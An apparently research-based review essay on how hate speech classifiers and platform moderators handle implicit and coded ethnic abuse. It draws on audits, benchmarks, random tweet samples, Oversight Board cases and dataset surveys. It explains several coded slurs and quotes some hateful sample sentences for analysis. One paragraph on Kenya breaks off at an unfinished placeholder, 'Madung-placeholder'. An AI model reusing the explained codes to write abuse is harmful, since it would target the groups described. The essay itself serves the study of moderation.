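Depending on the service, between 8% and 15% of the misses were attributed to a new or indirect name for the target group. This category comes closest to coded terms, though it isn't limited to them. Another 19% to 28% were attributed to other implicit hate, such as sarcasm. One ToxiGen statement ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It doesn't name a race, but readers can understand it without knowing a code.

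So Perspective's 75.4% is a miss rate for implicit abuse in general. The audit doesn't report a separate rate for coded terms, which could be higher or lower. In the audit, positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful statements. Ironic codes such as the Swedish insult "culture enricher" might be missed for the same reason.

The labels are uncertain too. The two readers thought that between 7% and 12% of the supposed misses weren't hateful at all, and they couldn't decide about another 12% to 18%. They had more doubts about ToxiGen than about HateXplain. When they coded the same texts independently, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

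Another problem with ToxiGen is that people don't necessarily write abuse the way a language model does. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark for hate written by language models, found that detectors could perform differently on machine-written and human-written texts about the same group. Parts of ToxiGen were also designed to be difficult for classifiers, which would tend to raise the miss rate. SBIC is a better guide to human writing, and Perspective missed 55% there. But not all of the abuse in SBIC is implicit. Twitch removed many SBIC messages about race, ethnicity and religion before they reached AutoMod, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that slurs were the reason.

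Balanced classes inflate precision on ToxiGen, as they do on the tweets that Magu and colleagues collected. There, 95% of what Perspective flagged on ToxiGen was hateful, but if only 1 in 100 posts were hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of 17%. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) similarly found that fully automated moderation of real tweets would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate.

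### Black, Asian, Latino and Jewish targets

HateCheck can't be used to compare racial groups, because Black people are the only one among its seven targets. The 2025 audit covers Black, Asian, Latino and Jewish people, but doesn't print a miss rate for each. Its main measure for groups is a "pinned" AUC. To calculate it, the auditors mixed texts about one group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset, and then measured how well each service ranked the mixture. A result of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. These are the results on ToxiGen:

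| Service | Black | Asian | Latino | Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 87% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Perspective | 75% | 85% | 72% | 81% |
| Amazon | 68% | 80% | 71% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 66% | 65% | 57% | 64% |
| Google | 66% | 75% | 73% | 49% |

OpenAI ranked texts about all four groups about equally well, so the difficulty of the texts alone doesn't explain why the other services' results were uneven. The differences between groups are hard to generalise. Perspective did worst on Latino targets on ToxiGen, but on Civil Comments it scored 98% for them, its best result for any group. That figure comes from only 130 comments, and the ToxiGen samples are also small, with 360 to 654 statements for each of these groups.

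AUC also doesn't show which kind of error a service made. Hartmann and colleagues report that services, especially Microsoft's, were more likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

The auditors found a possible reason by swapping group names, much as Mendelsohn and colleagues had done, but with ordinary names instead of codes. They replaced terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. Across the services, "Being White is fun" averaged 0.33, "Being Black is fun" 0.31, the Latino version 0.24 and the Asian version 0.21. In most of the tests, words for Latino people lowered the score relative to words for white people. A hateful post that names Latino people may therefore start from a lower score than one that names another group. The auditors suspect that the training data contained too few hateful examples about Asian and Latino people.

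With Jewish targets, the problem was mostly false alarms. The ToxiGen sample had 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jews, and Google flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. This explains its AUC of 49%, since a service that flags almost everything about a group is doing little more than detecting mentions of that group.

Other services made the same mistake less often. The word "jews" was among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms on HateXplain, as was "black" for Perspective on ToxiGen. The auditors also found that the services tended to flag too much harmless speech about Black people, including posts that used reclaimed slurs or quoted hate speech to oppose it. A filter can thus flag a Jewish user's post about Jews but miss an attack on "globalists".

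### Newer systems

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and sites that used it could get very different results depending on which replacement they choose. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built more than 1.3 million sentences from a fixed set of parts and ran them through seven systems. The hateful sentences scored an average of 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.514 on Perspective, with OpenAI's service and four large language models in between. A site that moved from Perspective to Mistral and kept its old threshold would flag far more posts.

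Their test provides little evidence about coded terms, because every sentence names its target with either an ordinary label or a slur. It does show that systems differ in how they treat slurs in context. Some sentences put a slur into a compliment, such as "All [slur] are great people." According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems judged the sentences by their overall sentiment.

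Reclaimed slurs are the reverse of coded terms, because the word looks abusive but the meaning may be friendly. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 social media posts, a third of which contained the n-word. At least five people from the community concerned had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. On posts containing the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the majority judgment less often than chance would predict. Llama 3 did best, with a kappa of only 0.04.

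The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators had to assume the author belonged to the group, whereas a moderation system has only the text. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use, was designed mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, not social media posts. A site that used it as a filter would still get those results.

Chance and Chang also tried to correct the systems by changing their instructions. ShieldGemma improved the most when they added to its written policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, which raised its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. But the change lowered the estimated probability of a violation for both kinds of posts, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had become more lenient in general, but no better at telling the two uses apart.

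Recent language models do very well on explicit hate. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese companies in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of hateful cases classified correctly and the percentage of harmless cases classified correctly, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. But HateCheck does not test coded terms, so a model could get a perfect score without knowing any of them.

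Wang and Song used its templates to check whether the models treated all seven groups alike. For each of 421 templates, they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six:

excess error for group *g* = average over templates of [*e*(*g*) − mean of *e* for the other six groups]

Here *e* is 1 if the model misclassifies the sentence and 0 otherwise. A template that the model misclassifies for every group adds nothing to the average, while one that it misclassifies only for Black people adds 1 to the total for Black people. The researchers calculated this separately for hateful and harmless templates.

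None of the four models missed hate against Black people clearly more often than hate against the other groups. Two missed hate against women more often, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. It passed the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate political commentary.

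The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists national and ethnic origin as protected characteristics but doesn't mention immigrants. With it in the prompt, Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model let through 13 hateful sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list.

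## Samples of real posts: how classifiers perform on ordinary traffic

Hateful posts are rare on most real sites, unlike in HateCheck or the balanced datasets of the 2025 audit. To test classifiers on ordinary traffic, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, started with all of the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000 tweets.

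Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. Hateful tweets attacked or threatened people because of a group they belonged to. Offensive tweets contained insults or swearing but no such attack or threat. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

These figures include hatred of political groups, so "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful. In the German sample, politics made up 66% of all hate. Largely the same team later labelled bigger samples from the same day for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using Twitter's own policy, which did not protect political groups. Under that policy, the average was 0.29%, and the most common targets were groups defined by race, ethnicity or national origin.

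### Average precision

Tonneau and colleagues measured performance by average precision, which does not depend on a threshold. A classifier's scores put the posts in order, from most to least likely to be hateful. Going down the list, one stops at each hateful post and works out the precision so far, meaning the share of posts up to that point that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of those values:

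AP = (1/*H*) × sum of the precision at each hateful post

Here *H* is the number of hateful posts. Suppose a list of ten posts has three hateful ones, ranked first, fourth and tenth. Precision is 1/1 at the first hateful post, 2/4 at the second and 3/10 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 60%. It would be 100% if the three hateful posts came first. On a long list in random order, it would be close to the share of posts that are hateful.

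Across all the systems and samples, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well classifiers work in practice, which is the right conclusion for someone running a site. But the three numbers don't measure how much worse the classifiers are at classifying real tweets, because the share of hateful posts also differs. About two thirds of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so ranking them at random would give an average precision of roughly 67%, compared with 0.7% on the tweets.

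The 9.4% also includes weak systems, including two language models that were small even by 2024 standards. Counting only the best system for each of the twelve samples raises the average to about 20%. Perspective, which the researchers judged by its identity attack score, was the best system on ten of them. Still, no threshold gave the best system both precision and recall above 50% on any sample.

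The follow-up study tested a much larger language model, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging so many others that its precision was very low.

### Which posts the classifiers missed

Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if its score from the best system was not in the top 1%. Political hate made up a larger share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in ten of the twelve samples, and hate based on gender did so in seven. Racial hate made up a smaller share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in eight samples, and religious hate did so in ten.

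So the classifiers usually found racial hate more easily than political hate. The researchers did not count coded tweets separately, so this result does not show that the classifiers found coded racial hate. A classifier that catches most tweets containing racial slurs could produce the same result while missing every code word.

The best clue about coded tweets is disagreement between annotators. The missed tweets included a significantly higher share that only two of the three annotators had labelled "hateful". Some of these may have used a code that the third annotator didn't know, but others may have been borderline insults or unclear jokes.

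Many false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. On average, these took up nearly a third of the top 50 places in each sample. Classifiers easily confuse hate with swearing and insults that don't target a group, which are far more common than hate. Other false alarms quoted hateful remarks to object to them.

The results for the four countries varied widely:

| Country | Share of tweets that were hateful | Best system | Average precision |
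|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | Perspective | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | Classifier trained on Nigerian tweets | 30.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | Perspective | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | Perspective | 9.1% |

Perspective did much better on Indian tweets than on American ones, even though most English training data come from the United States. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that which groups are targeted matters more than the amount of data. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, and datasets about India cover it well. Political hate is common in the American sample but rare in academic datasets. Across the twelve samples, average precision was higher where the targets in existing datasets more closely resembled those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but it was not significantly correlated with the number of labelled examples.

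There are only twelve samples, and part of the gap between India and the United States may arise because hateful tweets were more than three times as common in the Indian sample, which by itself raises average precision. In both countries, Perspective's average precision was about 25 times what ranking the tweets at random would give.

The Kenyan figure is based on 31 hateful tweets, so it is very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. In Nigeria, Perspective scored 8.6%, far below the classifier trained on local tweets. That classifier had some advantage because the annotators' guidelines drew partly on the definition of hate used to train it.

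Low precision matters less if people check what the classifier flags. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators who reviewed the top-scoring 1% of tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. If they reviewed 10%, they would find 70% to 90% in most samples, but in English that would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* gives a more optimistic view of human review. It found about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, and it ranked tweets partly by the attention they had received, so that moderators saw the most influential ones first. In a simulation, preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. But if a code word lowers a tweet's score, as it did in the controlled tests, the tweet may never reach a moderator who could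 recognise the code.

### Perspective and antisemitic posts

Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, ran 3,642 German posts from the Covid-19 pandemic through Perspective. About 3,200 were Telegram messages from channels that spread conspiracy theories or opposed pandemic restrictions. The other 400 or so were tweets about the German protest movement against the restrictions, which the researchers had found with keywords related to antisemitism. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how common antisemitism is, but it contains far more coded posts than a random sample of the same size would.

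Nine researchers labelled the posts. Most posts had only one annotator, but in a check on 445 others the annotators agreed closely about what was antisemitic (kappa 0.84). They marked 679 posts as expressing or discussing antisemitism and sorted them by type. The largest group, about 41%, was "encoded" antisemitism, which attacks supposed elites through codes or stereotypes without mentioning Jews or Israel, for example by blaming the Rothschilds or "high finance" for the pandemic. This category is somewhat broader than coded terms because it also covers metaphors of vermin and disease. Another 29% was explicit. Most of the rest made comparisons with the Holocaust, such as likening unvaccinated people to Jews under the Nazis.

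Perspective's median identity attack score was 0.83 for explicit posts and 0.53 for encoded posts. Its median severe toxicity score for encoded posts was 0.29. At a toxicity threshold of 0.5, Perspective would have missed more than half of the encoded posts and about a third of the explicit ones. It would have missed more at the more common thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8.

The 679 posts included some that criticised antisemitism, so not all of those below the threshold were abuse. Posts criticising antisemitism tended to score higher than posts endorsing it. A sentence about the Holocaust's unique contempt for humanity scored 0.79 for toxicity, while a flat denial of the Holocaust scored 0.13. The miss rates for posts that endorsed antisemitism may therefore have been higher than the overall rates.

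Mihaljević and Steffen also replaced words for Jews with codes in 89 explicitly antisemitic posts. The scores fell in most cases, as they did in the English test by Mendelsohn and colleagues, which used templates rather than real posts.

A larger study, *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* (Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević, 2024), used Perspective to score about 57,000 English, French and German comments from news sites and social media. The comments responded to events that the researchers expected to provoke antisemitism, but the researchers did not filter them by keyword. Experts had labelled about 3,500 of the comments as antisemitic, and Perspective gave 75% of those a toxicity score below 0.5.

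Its identity attack scores depended heavily on whether a comment contained a word such as "Jew" or "Israel":

| | Median score without such a word | Median score with such a word |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic comments | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Other comments | 0.15 | 0.59 |

A typical comment that mentioned Jews or Israel without being antisemitic scored higher than a typical antisemitic comment that mentioned neither. More than a quarter of the antisemitic comments contained no word for Jews or Israel, and at a threshold of 0.5 Perspective would have missed at least half of those. It would also have flagged at least half of the 7,769 non-antisemitic comments that did contain such a word. That is about 3,900 comments, more than all the antisemitic comments in the collection.

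Some of those 3,900 may have been abusive in another way, for instance towards Muslims, but others clearly weren't. Steffen and colleagues quote a comment, scored 0.80, that says Jews need their own state. Another, scored 0.78, asks whether Jews came from another planet as part of a plea to treat all people as equals.

The word "Juden" ("Jews") itself raises a post's identity attack score, so any higher scores for comments about Jews and Israel may not be due only to angry discussion of these subjects. Mihaljević and Steffen added the hashtag "#Juden" to the end of each of their 679 posts and changed nothing else. The score rose by 0.2 on average, and the share of posts above 0.5 went from 72% to 96%. The effect nearly disappeared in posts of more than 2,000 characters, but that may only be because Perspective didn't process the hashtag. Hartmann and colleagues note in the 2026 critique that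 Perspective scored just the first 501 characters of a text.

### How a good overall figure can hide missed codes

An invented example shows how these differences affect the usual measures. Suppose a site receives 100,000 posts, of which 700 are hateful, the same share as in the random tweets. Of those 700, 70 use coded terms and 630 are explicit. A classifier catches 80% of the explicit posts and 20% of the coded ones, and flags 1% of the harmless posts.

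| | Posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 630 | 504 | 126 |
| Coded hate | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Harmless | 99,300 | 993 | 98,307 |

The classifier catches 518 of the 700 hateful posts, an overall recall of 74%. Readers can't tell from that figure that it misses four out of five coded posts. If it missed all of them, overall recall would still be 72%. Raising recall on coded posts from 20% to 80% would greatly help the people they attack, but it would raise overall recall by only six points.

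With 518 correct flags and 993 false alarms, precision is 34%. An operator who finds that too low will probably raise the threshold for flagging posts. Coded posts tend to score lower, so they are likely to be among the first to fall below it.

Precision is much higher when hate is more common. Chapelan, Ascone and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Antisemitism*, examined comments on three news events, including antisemitic statements by the rapper Kanye West. Between 7% and 14% of the comments were antisemitic, depending on the event and country. Some were coded, such as a comment on a *Guardian* Facebook post that put "They" in triple parentheses and claimed that they controlled everything. If 10% of posts were hateful, the invented classifier would have a precision of 89% with the same error rates.

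The false-alarm rate would probably rise above 1% in such a discussion, though, because many of the harmless comments would mention Jews, and Perspective gave such comments high scores. The error rates from a random sample of tweets therefore may not apply to the threads where moderators most need help.

### Too few coded posts to count

Random samples give a realistic mix of posts, but they contain very few coded ones. At the rate in the invented example, a sample of 20,000 tweets would include about 14. If a classifier caught 3 of them, its measured recall would be 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 51%. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found only 58 hateful tweets among 30,000 real ones in English. If a tenth of those were coded, there would be about six to study, or one or two per target group.

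To collect 100 coded posts at the invented rate, researchers would have to label about 143,000 posts. With three annotators per post, that comes to roughly 430,000 labels for one language. The follow-up study needed 1.6 million labels for its 540,000 tweets, and its researchers call this the largest manual labelling effort in hate speech research so far. Choosing posts by channel or keyword, as Mihaljević and Steffen did, takes far less labelling. But keywords only find codes the researchers already know, and the results can't show how often a classifier would miss coded posts in ordinary traffic.

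Annotators can also miss the codes, which makes a classifier's recall look better than it is. Suppose the annotators in the invented example recognised none of the 70 coded posts and labelled them all harmless. The classifier's measured recall would rise from 74% to 80%, because the posts it was worst at detecting would no longer count as abuse. The 14 coded posts it had correctly flagged would count as false alarms.

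The follow-up study partly guarded against this. Its lead researcher reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful, so a tweet could get a second look even if only one of its three annotators knew the code. If none of them knew it, nobody looked at the tweet again.

Language models can label far more posts than people can. For *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), researchers used an open model from OpenAI to label posts about Jewish or Israeli affairs from before and after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. It marked 15.9% of the Telegram posts (10,726) and 1.7% of the Facebook posts (1,028) as antisemitic. That is enough to compare different kinds of antisemitism, which no random sample of tweets has allowed. However, the researchers warn that their method probably overestimates how common some categories are. They also read the reasons models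 gave for wrong labels and found that some, particularly from smaller models, had no basis in the post.

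## Case reports: coded ethnic slurs in moderation decisions and conflicts

Individual cases can sometimes show why a particular coded post stayed online, which error rates can't, if the platform has had to explain what its software and moderators did. The most detailed accounts come from the Oversight Board, which rules on appeals against decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which was called Facebook until 2021. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations.

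Such cases cannot be used to estimate how often moderation fails. The Board takes up a small number of appeals that raise difficult questions, and journalists mostly write about failures. A coded post that a filter removes without complaint does not become a case.

### A play on a known slur

In November 2020, during the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, a Facebook user posted old photographs of churches in Baku, the Azerbaijani capital. The Russian text said that Armenians had built the city and lamented the destruction of their heritage there. It described Azerbaijanis as nomads with no history and called them "taziks". The word means "washbowl" in Russian but sounds like "azik", an insulting term for an Azerbaijani. Facebook removed the post, which had been seen more than 45,000 times, and the Oversight Board upheld the removal in *Armenians in Azerbaijan*.

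Facebook could decode the word because "aziks" was already on its internal list of slurs, which it compiles with advice from regional experts and civil society groups. A linguistic report commissioned by the Oversight Board confirmed the wordplay. The user had also tried to disguise the spelling, which suggested to the Board that the user knew Facebook banned such language. A code word like "googles", which does not sound like any slur, would have been harder to trace.

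Facebook was right to remove the post, but this doesn't show that a classifier detected the pun, because the Board did not report whether software or another user first flagged the post. Some Board members thought it disproportionate to delete a whole post about a matter of public concern because of one word, and would have considered a warning screen. Another minority view was that comparing people to a washbowl was offensive but not dehumanising.

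### The Knin cartoon

In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers posted an altered version of Disney's "The Pied Piper". In this version, rats take over the city of Knin because they want a "pure rat country". A piper from the village of Čavoglave then lures them into a tractor, they disappear forever, and everyone else lives happily ever after.

The video never mentions Serbs, but its Croatian audience had plenty of clues that the rats represented them. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, and some of the Serbs who fled did so on tractors. Čavoglave is the birthplace of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb song about the war. The rats also sing about a Serbian leader from the Second World War. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon*, 397 users reported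 the video, 362 of them for hate speech. One commenter asked the page's owners to think of the damage they were doing to Croats living in Serbia.

Croatian-speaking reviewers assessed the video about 40 times and left it up every time. None of them passed it to Meta's specialist teams. After reviewers had cleared it often enough, software began rejecting new reports automatically. This saves people from reviewing the same post repeatedly, but here it also left a wrong decision in place. The video got more than 380,000 views.

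Meta reversed its decision only after the Board took up the case. It first explained that the video broke the spirit of its hate speech policy but not the letter, assuming that the policy did not cover attacks on a group identified only by implication. It later decided that the video broke the letter as well.

The Oversight Board concluded that the reviewers had made the same assumption and looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. This is likely, since Croatian speakers are unlikely to have missed the reference 40 times, and Meta had told them to apply the policy as written without judging intent. But the Board did not publish the reviewers' reasons, so some may have allowed the video for another reason, such as haste.

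The language model Hy4 applied its instructions just as narrowly in the HateCheck tests. Teaching a reviewer or a model more codes won't help if they apply the rule only to content that names the group. The Board told Meta to state in the policy that implicit references to a group count when people would reasonably understand them.

### Monkey emojis

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) describes two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta left both posts up, even though its policy gives comparing Black people to apes as an example of banned speech and its guidance for reviewers lists the monkey emoji as a possible way of making that comparison.

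The first, from Brazil, was a film clip of two men arguing over who owns a monkey. The user had labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys becoming prominent in Brazilian football, and captioned the clip with a monkey emoji. The second was a comment on an Irish Instagram video. The video condemned racist abuse of a Black woman, but the commenter hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street, using monkey emojis instead of a word for Black people.

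Meta's software flagged both posts as possible violations. A classifier then rated the Brazilian post harmless. It could not confidently identify the Irish comment as English, and took no action. Users reported both posts, but Meta's system did not prioritize the reports for human review. When those users appealed, reviewers decided both posts could stay.

Meta later gave several reasons for the reviewers' mistakes, including ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and misapplied guidance on emojis. A technical fault had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta removed both posts in July 2025, after the Oversight Board selected the cases.

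Meta deliberately accepted some of the risk of missing such posts. It said that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. It has also begun using large language models to give a second opinion, mainly on posts already flagged for removal, though they played no part in these two cases. A second opinion at that stage can prevent harmless posts from being removed, but it does little to catch abuse that the first classifier missed.

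Banning the emoji would not work either. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the emoji that got the most engagement over a year, and found that it usually accompanied animal videos, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users meant it as an insult, while others were describing racism or seemed to be joking about themselves.

The Board recommended that Meta audit its training data and add examples of hateful emoji use in all languages. New examples will help only if they are labeled correctly. Meta trains its classifiers on reports that people have reviewed, and human reviewers had cleared both of these posts.

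### "Kalar" in Myanmar

In Myanmar, "kalar" traditionally refers to people of Indian origin, but nationalists also use it as a slur for Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a persecuted minority. Burmese readers know the slur well, but a foreign company finds it much harder to detect because the same characters appear in many harmless words. Allan (2017), in *Hard Questions*, described Facebook's policy of removing the word when someone used it to attack a person or group and allowing other uses.

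In practice, Facebook removed far more than that. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) noted that the Burmese words for chair, split pea, camel and curtain all contain "kalar". Facebook removed a post about sitting on a chair, eating split pea curry and watching an Indian film, which a user had written to test the ban. It also removed another user's pun about curing back pain, because the Burmese for "cure?" looks almost the same as the slur. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat warned friends that Facebook had banned the word, Facebook deleted the warning and blocked the writer from posting for 24 hours.

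Users concluded that Facebook was searching for a string of characters, and the deletion of the pun supports that conclusion. A Facebook spokeswoman quoted by Rappler said only that its teams handled millions of reports a week and "sometimes make mistakes". Allan admitted that Facebook had struggled to enforce the policy because the context was hard to understand, but said it had since got it right.

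One user suggested that the filter check the neighbouring words and make exceptions for chairs and split peas. That would have saved many of the deleted posts, but a similar exception for camels would have let abuse through. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, abusers compared the Rohingya to camels because the Burmese word for camel contains "kalar".

The mistaken removals also lost Facebook goodwill among local technology workers who had been helping it find dangerous posts. WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reports that angry users blamed these workers.

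Meanwhile, real attacks stayed online. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (August 2018) reported more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims. One from December 2013, which had therefore survived the removals of 2017, called for people to fight "kalars" the way Hitler fought the Jews.

A Facebook official told Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of how computers often display its fonts, which made slurs hard to identify. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill every "kalar" in Myanmar into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation is not direct evidence of a missed slur.

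Facebook was also short of people who could read the posts. It had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. By June 2018, a contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing content from Myanmar, where Facebook had 18 million active users.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 Facebook posts that researchers judged serious enough to justify restriction under international law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Within a month, 132 of the posts had disappeared, though the researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the users had deleted them. They reported the other 100, and Facebook removed three, then 13 more after appeals, leaving 84 online.

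The researchers chose the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals from other groups, so the 36% that remained online is not a miss rate for Myanmar as a whole. Human Rights Myanmar also did not count coded posts separately. Still, the low success rate for reports suggests that users can do little about a post already online for a month.

### "Madoadoa" and "tugeges" in Kenya

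"Madoadoa" is Swahili for "spots" or "stains". According to Pulse Kenya, people used it during the violence after Kenya's 2007 election to turn ethnic communities against members of other groups living among them. At a rally in Eldoret on 8 January 2022, Senator Mithika Linturi urged local people to remove the "madoadoa" among them. He later apologised and said he had not meant to offend anyone.

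Kenyan authorities disagreed on how to treat the remark. Nairobi News' *Linturi a free man as court close ‘madoadoa’ case* reports that prosecutors withdrew the case because the police had not found enough evidence for incitement charges. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the state body responsible for ethnic relations, protested that there had been "a watertight case", according to the Nation. In April 2022, the commission put "madoadoa" on a public list of 23 coded terms that it considered hate speech.

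The list did not keep the word off TikTok. Madung-placeholder

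## Reviews of training data: which groups are covered and who labels the posts

A classifier trained on labelled posts can learn what "ceca" or "madoadoa" means in an attack only if someone collects such posts and the annotators recognise them as abuse. Reviews of public datasets give some idea of how often that happens, but are less informative about commercial systems, because companies such as Jigsaw and Meta keep much of their training data private.

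### Languages and countries

Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, searched three academic databases for papers published up to March 2022. They found 341 papers that introduced a total of 492 new datasets of hateful communication. English was the most common language, with 298 datasets (61%), followed by Arabic with 8%. Researchers at US institutions helped make 27% of the datasets, compared with about 12% each for India and the United Kingdom. More than half of the datasets used text from Twitter.

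Before 2017, researchers in only nine countries had contributed datasets, almost all of them in English. By 2022, the number of countries had reached 59. The review by Yu and colleagues may overstate the dominance of English because it excluded papers written in other languages.

A later survey, *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found a much lower share for English. It examined 75 hate speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages. English accounted for all of the datasets in 2016 but only 39% by 2023. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, since the later one covered fewer languages, counted only datasets that the researchers could obtain, and included a web search for each language. English's share fell in both, but some widely spoken languages still have very little data, such as Indonesian, with three datasets.

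The language of a dataset is a poor guide to which coded terms it contains. "Ceca" appears in English sentences, but an American dataset is unlikely to include it. Tonneau and colleagues therefore tried to work out where Twitter users in the datasets lived, using location tags and user profiles. They could place about 50,000 English tweets, 8% of the posts in the English datasets. Most of the users they located were in the United States or the United Kingdom, a far larger share than those countries have of the world's English speakers.

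The same word can need different labels in different countries. One short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in the UK. Many of the Arabic and Spanish datasets focus on a deliberately chosen country, but the English ones do not record where the posts or annotators came from. A site operator in Nairobi or Singapore therefore can't easily tell whether an English dataset suits local users.

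Some newer collections fill these gaps, such as the Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian samples in *HATEDAY* and the Singaporean comments in *LionGuard*. But random samples like those in *HATEDAY* are better for testing a classifier than for training one, because they contain so little hate.

### Groups named and groups present

Race was the most common target in the review by Yu and colleagues, featuring in 38% of the datasets, ahead of gender (35%) and religion (32%). Another 36% had no specified target group. Race was the most common target in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, while religion was the most common in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones.

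However, the review treats race as a single category, without separating abuse of Black people from abuse of Asian or Latino people. It therefore can't be used to test the suspicion raised in the 2025 audit of commercial services that training data contain too few hateful examples about Asian and Latino people. There could be plenty of data on racism overall but almost none on a particular ethnic group.

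A dataset also may not contain what its makers set out to collect. Yu and colleagues examined 15 widely cited English datasets. They compared the groups named in each paper's definition of hate with the groups that the dataset's makers took concrete steps to cover, for example by labelling them. The two lists matched in only three datasets. In seven, the makers named groups in the definition but did not label which group each post attacked. Annotators might read instructions that mentioned race and religion, but they only had to mark each post as hateful or not.

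Asking annotators only whether a post is hateful saves money, but it hides whether they understood a code. An annotator who marks "Globalists are disgusting" as hateful may know that "globalists" can mean Jews, or may just be reacting to "disgusting". If annotators also had to name the target, researchers could count how many had recognised the code.

Yu and colleagues searched the hateful posts for a list of group names and slurs to find out which groups the posts mentioned. In datasets with declared targets, posts about a single type of undeclared target made up 1% to 16% of the hateful posts. A classifier trained on such data may learn to flag unintended content. For example, a classifier meant to detect hate against women might learn to flag opposition to left-wing politics.

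The researchers checked 33 of the posts the search had matched and found that it had identified the right target in 21. They did not check how many targets it missed. The search found no target in 35% of the hateful posts across the 15 datasets. Many of these were probably personal insults, but they would also include any post that referred to its target only by an unlisted code word. The list includes "globalists", but as a nationality. So the review can't show how many coded posts the datasets contain, or which groups those posts attack.

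### Searching for abuse by keyword

Many researchers have avoided the cost of labelling huge random samples by searching for words they expect to find in abuse and labelling the results.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, point out that a collection made with a list of hate words misses any hate expressed without those words. Instead, they ran a large random sample of tweets through several models trained on five earlier datasets and pooled every tweet that at least one model scored above a fairly low threshold. Annotators then labelled a random selection from the pool and judged about 14% of those tweets hateful.

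They then measured how much of the hate a word list would have missed:

relative coverage = 100 × (*N* − *W*) / *W*

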